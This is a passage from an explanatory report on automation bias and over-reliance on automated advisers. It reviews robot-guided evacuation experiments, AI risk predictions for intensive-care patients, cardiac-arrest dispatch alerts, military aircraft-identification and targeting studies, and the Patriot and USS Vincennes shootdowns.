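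The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot guided half of them well and the other half badly, for example by entering the wrong room and driving in circles. Participants then shut the conference room door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article, while the experimenters filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

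The researchers then tested worse robot behaviour on another 16 people. In some sessions the robot broke down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter apologised and said that it was "broken again". In six sessions, according to slides by Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner (*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*), the robot responded to the emergency by pointing to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most of these six people still did not leave the way they had entered.

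In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so of the 16 people in the later sessions, 11 must have followed it, 2 waited and 3 left. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) counts one fewer person leaving, which makes little difference to the result.

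According to a column by members of the team in Communications of the ACM, most participants said afterwards that they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would program it to lead people astray. Several mentioned the lit sign. Others said they had not felt in immediate danger, or had thought the smoke was part of the experiment.

### Over-trust or a reasonable guess

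Following the robot in the main experiment was fairly sensible. The building's managers had apparently installed it to guide people out of fires, and it was pointing to a real exit, away from a route where participants could see smoke. People in fires also tend to leave by the door they came in through, even when another exit is nearer, so a good guide would sometimes send them a different way.

The robot's earlier mistakes should have made people less confident in it, but it made them while leading people to a conference room, which is a different task from finding an exit. The Berlin students similarly kept trusting their adviser's diagnoses after it had missed faults. Participants could also have trusted the robot less and still thought following it was the better option. The groups were also small. All 13 people who had earlier been guided badly followed the robot, but the true rate could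 be as low as about 75%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the robot's mistakes.

The dark-room test is stronger evidence of over-reliance because the robot's advice was visibly wrong. But only six people took part in it, and those who waited beside the robot had not fully accepted its advice. Wagner and colleagues also report that many participants did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. This looks like automation bias, whether or not the robot's directions were good.

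Wagner and colleagues doubt that following the robot showed trust, because people who never noticed another exit did not knowingly choose between two options. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said following it meant they had. The researchers suspect these participants worked out their answer from what they had done.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers say participants may also have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the study required it. According to Wagner's slides, participants rated the emergency as not very realistic. No group faced the smoke without a robot, so it is unclear how many people would have found the marked exit by themselves.

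A robot's apparent purpose affects how people treat it even when there is no emergency. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people walking alone let in a plain robot, but 16 of 21 did so when it carried cookies and said it was making a delivery. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" may have had a similar effect in the fire experiment.

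### Virtual emergencies

People were much less forgiving of a bad guide in computer simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice and could choose to have a robot guide them. Self-reported trust was 53% lower after poor guidance. People who said they trusted the robot were much more likely to use it (correlation 0.745).

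One explanation for the difference is that real danger makes people more trusting. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests this, and also that people in danger may want to hand responsibility to the robot. But calling the maze an emergency had the opposite effect, although participants were in no real danger. Wagner and colleagues report that a failure reduced people's willingness to follow the robot by 50% when their character's survival was at stake, compared with 30% when they were playing for a cash bonus.

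The way the experiments presented the choice may matter more. Participants in the mazes had to say whether they wanted the robot's help before they set off. In a later virtual experiment, the robot got lost on the way to a meeting room, much as it did in the real building, then asked people whether they wanted it to guide them out, and many refused. Nobody asked participants this question during the smoke emergency in the real building. If this explains the difference, asking people whether they want the robot's help could make them consider their options, much as a forcing step does. No experiment has tested this by asking the question in a real building.

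### Later evacuation experiments

In a larger experiment with real people and a real robot, almost the same proportion followed the robot. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The study had 112 participants, and 95.28% followed.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition of what appears to be the same experiment, in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot. Both exits were usable and clearly signed, so those who followed lost at most a little time. The result confirms that people follow robots when an alarm sounds, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one into danger.

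*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality experiment that avoids several of these problems. A robot shows participants around a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. Before the emergency, participants also have time to explore freely, and they know that they can use any exit. Then a gunman attacks. The robot tells participants to hide when they could escape through nearby exits, and later tries to lead them past those exits towards the gunman. In a comparison group, the robot switches off when the attack begins, which shows what people do without advice.

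This design can distinguish over-reliance from a reasonable guess, because the robot's advice is bad and participants can see other people escaping. Holbrook and colleagues write that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures for how many followed the robot.

Robots could also cause omission errors. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may wait for a robot to arrive before they start to leave. An experiment in which the robot is already outside the door cannot detect this.

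### Good and bad predictions about patients

When nearly everyone in an experiment follows the adviser, the results show little about whether people can tell good advice from bad. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University test this with a method called *Joint Activity Testing*. They give people and an AI system increasingly challenging cases, including some where the AI does badly, and measure how people perform with and without its help.

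Their largest study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, had 462 participants, including 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its annotations of relevant data, both, or neither.

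Participants counted as doing well if they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about other patients. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

A decline of more than 100% is possible because the score measures a difference. Suppose people without AI rate their concern 4 points higher for emergency patients than for non-emergency patients. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A decline of 100% would close it, and a decline of 120% would leave people 0.8 points more concerned about the non-emergency patients. The most misleading predictions therefore left participants largely unable to tell the two kinds of patient apart, although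 people without AI found these cases easy.

Participants could see the patient's readings throughout, so access to independent evidence did not protect them. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

A hospital that saw only the average result would miss this problem. If the AI gave its best kind of prediction in 90% of cases and its worst in 10%, participants would score roughly 43% better overall than without it.

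The study is a limited guide to emergencies. About 97% of the participants were students, and all participants rated old cases, so hesitating could not harm a patient. They also could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The researchers argue that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to test that claim.

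### Dispatchers who miss what the software catches

Emergency workers can also fail to act on correct advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in Copenhagen of software that analyzed emergency calls and flagged possible cardiac arrests. The software flagged 5,242 calls, and dispatchers saw the alert in a random half of them.

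| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference was not significant, with an approximate 95% interval from 2 points worse to 7 points better. This was disappointing because the software had detected 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it.

Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that the software flagged, so the alerts could help in only a few cases. Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, since there were about seven false ones for every correct one. Treating every alert as an arrest would make sense only if missing an arrest does more than about seven times as much harm as responding to a false alert. That is plausible when the patient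 may die within minutes, but dispatchers who see mostly false alerts may not weigh the harms this way.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how nurses tire of alerts about patients who are clearly not at risk. A warning not to trust the software could make this worse.

Alerts may help when they are part of a wider plan. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,938 patients at one hospital. Among patients covered by an AI warning programme, the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower. The study was not randomized, so other differences between patients may explain part of the result. It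 also does not show how often staff accepted wrong alerts or ignored correct ones.

### Tested methods and recommended ones

Researchers have tested few countermeasures to over-reliance in emergency-like conditions, and some of those made people follow advice more. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd went another. People followed the robot more often when it explained its directions. Whether this would save lives or lead to deaths depends on whether the robot or the crowd is right.

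In virtual offices, a robot that had got lost could regain people's trust by apologizing or promising to do better, especially if it did so during the emergency. According to Wagner's slides, trust was about 70% in that case, compared with about 23% when the message came right after the mistake.

Only a mistake during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot in the fire experiment, and some followed it even then. Designers cannot add such mistakes to a real evacuation. Robinette recommends that robots tell people when not to trust them, and the column in Communications of the ACM suggests making robots less human-like, having them detect whether users are paying attention, and letting people learn how robots can fail. These remain proposals, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that the effect of a human-like appearance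 on evacuees was still a matter of speculation.

Morey and colleagues recommend that organisations test people and an AI system together before adopting it for safety-critical work, using cases where the AI does well and cases where it fails. This can reveal a dangerous pattern before a patient is at risk, though it does not make people less reliant on the system.

### Preparing before the emergency

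Training people beforehand may work better in an emergency than forcing a delay or adding another step that slows the decision. This is an inference, because none of these studies compares the two. People can train when they have time to check the advice, and trainers can give them the feedback that a real emergency lacks. For example, a fire drill could include a robot that points to a dead end, and the trainer could explain the mistake straight away.

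Preparation can also make checks faster. In the earlier fire example, a ten-second look around in a fast-spreading fire was worthwhile only if the robot was wrong more than about 19% of the time. If people already knew where the exits were and could check in one second, checking would be worthwhile if the robot was wrong more than about 2% of the time.

The fire experiment is a reason for caution because people followed the robot minutes after seeing it fail. Watching a robot get lost on the way to a meeting is much weaker preparation than practice with failures. But even practice with failures gave the Berlin students only narrow protection, so a drill with a robot that points to a dead end might not prepare people for one that never arrives.

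The virtual apologies also suggest that a message during an emergency can have more influence than an earlier one. People would notice a red light on a faulty robot almost immediately, and it might work better than a lesson they have forgotten. The light would help only if the robot could detect its own fault, and people might take an unlit light as proof that the robot's directions were right.

Hospitals and emergency services can train nurses and dispatchers repeatedly, but a visitor to an office building may have no training and never have seen the robot. For visitors, clear exit signs and thorough testing of the robot are more practical than a course on when to doubt it.

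## Experiments on military decisions

Armed forces can train soldiers for years before sending them into combat with an automated adviser, so soldiers should be easier to prepare than visitors to an office building. Automated military advisers identify aircraft, label people and objects in video, and recommend targets. Civilians can die if a soldier accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects the adviser's correct identification of a target as civilian.

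Researchers disagree about whether officers will trust AI advisers too much or too little, and experiments have produced support for both sides. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will approve whatever an AI system recommends. He objects that these scholars often have no evidence for this, and that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. But high stakes could also make people defer. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, point out that someone who follows an adviser can share the blame if the decision goes wrong, which they call "moral buffering".

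### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from experiments on civilians. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 135 university students and 423 adults online. The students worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, and the online adults worked with a virtual robot.

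On each of 12 missions, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. The robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The briefing included images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its opinions were random or whether their own answers were right.

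| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed on half of the missions and made little difference on the rest, so accuracy over all 12 missions fell by roughly 9 and 12 percentage points, about half the drops shown in the table.

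The students showed some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, they followed about 72% of its right corrections and 53% of its wrong ones, a d′ of 0.5. The same calculation for the online adults gives 62% and 70%, which would mean they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, so the assumption probably fails for that group.

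Changing an answer was often reasonable given what participants believed. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, people who changed their answer had been less confident in it (about 49 on a 100-point scale) than people who kept it (about 66). They were wrong to believe that the robot was good at the task, but almost nothing in the experiment could correct that belief. The only clue was that the robot disagreed with them in six of 12 missions. Two judges who are both better than chance, and who make their mistakes independently, should agree more than half the time, so the disagreements suggested that at least one of them was guessing but did not show which one.

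The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people deferred to it. Adults who took part online changed their answer in 65% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box and in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing, for example by making people deliberate before they see the advice. But their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, as in the "decide first" designs, and still abandoned it most of the time. The researchers did not test a version without the first answer, so answering first may have helped a little. They also stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

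### Aircraft identification and experience with AI

Military users will have more experience with AI than most of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether such experience changes how people use advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they surveyed only urban residents. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

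People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If experience causes the pattern, a short introduction to AI could turn a sceptical recruit into an over-reliant one. The consultants who did worse after brief training in prompting may be an example. But the survey compared people who already had different levels of experience, and they will also have differed in other ways, such as education and age.

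The top of the curve is also weak evidence about experts. The researchers' measure combined knowledge of AI with everyday exposure to it, such as having used a translation app or a voice assistant, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. People who relied on AI a moderate amount did not necessarily rely on it appropriately.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The advice was right or wrong at random. They measured over-reliance using only the easier pictures, which showed enough of the aircraft for participants to check the advice.

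| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice followed | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the last row are about twice those in the second because the two rows have different denominators. The second row's 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all decisions with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half of the decisions, or roughly 258 for the cadets and 796 for the civilians, and the shares of these in which people followed it are 8% and 18%. The last row's 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of the wrong-advice decisions alone, which also adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge and opinions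 of AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for rejecting correct advice. If cadets received correct advice about 258 times, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected it 89% of the time, which is hard to believe of people who were usually right on their own. The researchers probably counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, including answers that already matched the AI's recommendation.

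Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians rejected right advice about equally often, and that both groups did so far more often than they followed wrong advice. Both conclusions are doubtful if the count of rejections includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. Cadets were more accurate than civilians during practice, so more of their 229 "rejections" may have been agreements. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

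### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the civilians in many other ways. All the cadets attended one American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

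The cadets and civilians differed most in skill. In practice rounds with no time pressure, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to try an adviser's answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of skill's effect.

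The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not matter because the aircraft task stayed the same. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022, and people who have used a chatbot may have seen it make mistakes.

Their statistical model gives little support to the idea that AI education was the cause. Once the model accounted for group, background in AI did not predict how often people followed wrong advice. (The model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.) Cadets may instead have had less confidence in the AI's accuracy. Civilians were more likely to agree than disagree that AI is generally more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, whereas cadets were more likely to disagree, by 7 points. The two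 groups still had almost the same overall score for trust in AI, so a general questionnaire would have missed the difference in how they used it.

### Labels on a battlefield video

In the Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, trainee officers mostly ignored the adviser. They played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away and had to shoot only people who showed hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which someone appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried text labels like those from object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

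Fifty-four trainees saw clear footage. The labels made no difference to them, so the researchers blurred the footage and tested another 27.

| Label | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper presents these as results for one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match its totals for both sets. None of the differences was significant. With so few trainees, the results for the blurred clips could not rule out a gain in accuracy of up to about 9 percentage points from correct labels compared with incorrect ones.

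The trainees were right to ignore labels that were wrong about half the time, so their behavior is weak evidence that soldiers would also ignore a good adviser. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. They also had plenty of time and could usually see what the person was holding.

Trainees did often mistake one object, an oddly shaped camera, for a rifle. For the set of clips where people carried one or the other, the researchers estimated from their model that trainees who saw clear footage of someone in military clothing made the right decision 94% of the time if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was a camera. They would therefore have shot about two thirds of those holding cameras. A trustworthy label would have been most useful here. The researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, but these figures suggest the opposite. Trainees also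 remained very confident when they were wrong.

According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, it would be hasty to conclude that such advisers will have no effect in real battles.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky tested his objection with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI adviser used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports that they found no evidence of automation bias.

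The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to find out whether military personnel defer more to AI or to human analysts. This comparison could show which source people prefer, but probably not how often they accept wrong advice. Measuring over-reliance would also require proposed strikes that participants should refuse, and neither the plan nor Shereshevsky's account describes any.

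Suppose officers consider 20 strikes that they ought to refuse. They approve 17 when a human analyst recommends them and 15 when the AI does. A researcher comparing the two would correctly report that officers trust the AI less than the analyst. But the officers would still have accepted 75% of the AI's wrong recommendations, which is more over-reliance than most of the civilian experiments found.

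It is also unclear whether the extra information improved anyone's judgement. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But the gap between the two sources could have closed because people approved more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the human analysts' strikes, and either change could be good or bad depending on the strikes. In several civilian studies, explanations made people accept more advice whether or not it was right. A reader's summary below Schneier's post suggests that only the second experiment included the extra information. If so, the researchers compared two separate experiments, and other differences between them may explain part of the change.

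### The number of recommendations

Approval rates also leave out how many recommendations an officer receives. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 60% of the human analysts' targets and only 40% of the AI's, they would approve 60 strikes a year from the analysts and about 7,300 from the AI, so their distrust of the AI would do little to limit the destruction. He stresses that this concern rests on theory rather than experiments, and that all these strikes could be lawful.

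An adviser can also influence a decision before anyone accepts or rejects its advice. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI system that highlights only one building on a targeting screen full of them. The commander may judge that building carefully and never consider the others. None of these experiments measured this effect, because the researchers chose which case each participant saw.

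### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other partly because they tested different things.

| | Drone simulation | Aircraft test | Australian clips | Israeli replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students, online adults | General public, cadets | Trainee officers | Military personnel |
| Evidence besides the advice | Memory of a brief image | A picture, for up to 10 seconds | Video of about 20 seconds | Intelligence about a target |
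| Source of the advice | Robot | AI or human analyst | AI labels | AI or human analysts |
| Main measure | Changed answer after disagreement | Changed answer after advice | Right decision to shoot or not | Approved the strike |

The main reason Holbrook's participants followed the adviser and the Australian trainees did not is probably that the two groups had different evidence. In the drone simulation, the symbol had vanished, so people had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's opinion. The trainees could watch the person on the screen and trusted what they saw. The confidence ratings in the drone simulation fit this explanation, since people who felt sure of their memory were more likely to keep their answer.

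Feedback may also have mattered. The drone participants had no way to discover that the robot was unreliable, whereas the trainees noticed that some labels were wrong. If the drone participants had learned the right answer after each mission, they might soon have stopped following the robot's advice.

The effect of military training is harder to determine. Soldiers and civilians did the same task only in the aircraft test, and those groups differed in skill as well as training. Comparing the drone participants with the Israeli personnel would be even less informative, because the task, the adviser and the measure also differed.

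High stakes did not prevent over-reliance in the drone simulation, although participants said they took the task seriously. The stakes did make people reluctant to kill. In both of Holbrook's experiments, when the robot disagreed, participants were less likely to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". This caution is different from distrust of machines, because a cautious person would resist an adviser that recommends a strike but welcome one that recommends holding fire.

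The Israeli experiments come closer to isolating distrust of machines because they compared AI with human analysts. The aircraft test also compared the two and found no distrust of AI among cadets, who changed their answer in 6.5% of cases with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. But the cadets were making a quick choice about a picture, not deciding whether to approve a strike that would kill bystanders. The Israeli experiments also varied the stakes, and the preference for human analysts was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This supports Shereshevsky's view that people are more reluctant to rely on machines when more is at stake.

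The dispute is also partly about what "automation bias" means. Shereshevsky treats it as deferring to AI more than to people, while critics of military AI worry that officers will approve bad targets without looking at the evidence. Both sides could be right, because an officer who trusts human analysts more than AI may still approve bad targets without looking at the evidence.

### Testing countermeasures on military users

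None of these experiments randomly assigned military users to a countermeasure and then compared how often they accepted wrong and right advice. The aircraft test came closest, by randomly describing each adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases after reading the first description and 4.6% after the second. The rates for civilians were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

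Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but doing so could not have helped them in the experiment because the advice was right equally often under both descriptions. The figures also combine right and wrong advice, so they cannot show whether cadets relied on the adviser more wisely. Honest test results might help more in real use, where a well-tested adviser should be more accurate.

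Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding AI-assisted scenarios to officer training so that trainees learn the limits of these systems. This resembles the practice with failures that reduced some errors among the Berlin students. Such training could also make officers too distrustful, since many of the trainees in Boshuijzen-van Burken's own study distrusted every later label after seeing one mistake. A course would need to measure whether officers still accept correct advice afterwards.

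A proper trial would be larger than the cadet study. If officers followed 8% of wrong recommendations and a course halved this, researchers would need about 550 decisions with wrong advice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more if some officers were consistently more careful than others. The cadets made only about 260 decisions with wrong advice on the easier pictures. If each officer saw ten wrong recommendations, each group would need at least 55 officers. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, each officer would have to judge about 200 cases. An adviser that was right half the time would reduce this to 20, but the officers would soon learn to doubt it.

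## Military systems in the field

After a real incident, investigators have to work out whether people trusted an automated adviser too much or went wrong for some other reason. The difference matters because most of the methods tested in the laboratory address only over-trust. The invoice clerk could approve a bad payment, or refuse a good one, in several ways:

| Cause | What happens to the clerk | What might help |
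|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | The totals differ, but she doesn't look | Practice with failures, easier checks |
| Bad data | The purchase order on file is out of date, so checking it confirms the error | Newer or independent records |
| Rules | Her manager tells her to approve whatever the adviser recommends | A different rule |
| Wrongful distrust or misreading | The adviser is right, but she rejects or misreads its output | Clearer displays, practice with correct advice |

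Military incidents often combine several of these causes.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects on the radar and, depending on the mode, either recommends firing or fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on April 2, killing three airmen.

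Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its Tornado inquiry in 2004. The Patriot system's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and they lacked some of the communications equipment they needed to consult other units. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

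Practice with false alarms would have filled that gap, but it might not have been enough. The Berlin students could check a diagnosis against instrument readings, whereas this crew had little independent evidence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them had the missile been real.

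The Hornet shootdown involved a different kind of error, because the computer misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. On this account, nobody accepted a wrong recommendation. The crew needed to know which mode the system was in, and a forcing step before acceptance would have come too late.

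The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. About 31% of its alarms would then have been wrong, even though it was 99.99% accurate about friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would have had little reason to hesitate. In the actual campaign, two engagements hit friendly aircraft, which was 18% of the 11 engagements in total.

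The board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better communication between units, neither of which could be achieved by making operators more sceptical.

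### Changing how crews train

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the shootdowns. He found that crews had mostly practised routine drills, which did little to prepare them to judge unusual cases. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, but neither the design nor the training had dealt with the problem adequately. Hawley wanted crews to have longer, more demanding training that developed expertise.

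*Patriot Wars* (2017) argues that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained. It also expresses doubt that people can stay vigilant for long periods and then take over within seconds. Training can therefore help crews recognize false alarms, but it may do much less to help them stay vigilant and take over quickly.

In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems do similar jobs, but the Army relied more on automatic operation, while the Navy kept people more closely involved and trained them to understand and configure the system. They conclude that an organisation's rules and training can affect automation bias as much as the technology does.

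The comparison is useful but can't isolate the effect of training. Navy crews also work on ships, with different sensors, careers and chains of command, and in 2003 they did not face the same mixture of threats and friendly aircraft as the Patriot units. Human control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the worst error involving Aegis, the crew got the facts wrong even though the system's data were correct.

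### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data from Aegis showing that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But people in the ship's control room reported that it was descending, and one operator had linked it to a military code, probably picked up from a different aircraft at the airport. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

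The recorded data suggest that the crew needed to believe the altitude readings, so a warning to be more sceptical of Aegis could have made matters worse. Popular accounts often describe the opposite problem. In *Wired for War* (2009), for example, P. W. Singer describes a crew who trusted a computer that had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. If that were true, the remedy would be to make crews more sceptical of the system.

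The Aegis display was unclear, so distrust alone does not explain the crew's error. It showed altitude as a number, and operators had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts also noted that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

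Training crews only to question automated systems would not have addressed the main problem. A display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than any lesson on automation bias, as might a procedure for reading out two altitudes before firing, provided it took only a few seconds. The Navy responded partly with a research programme on decision-making under stress, which developed team training and better displays.

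### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

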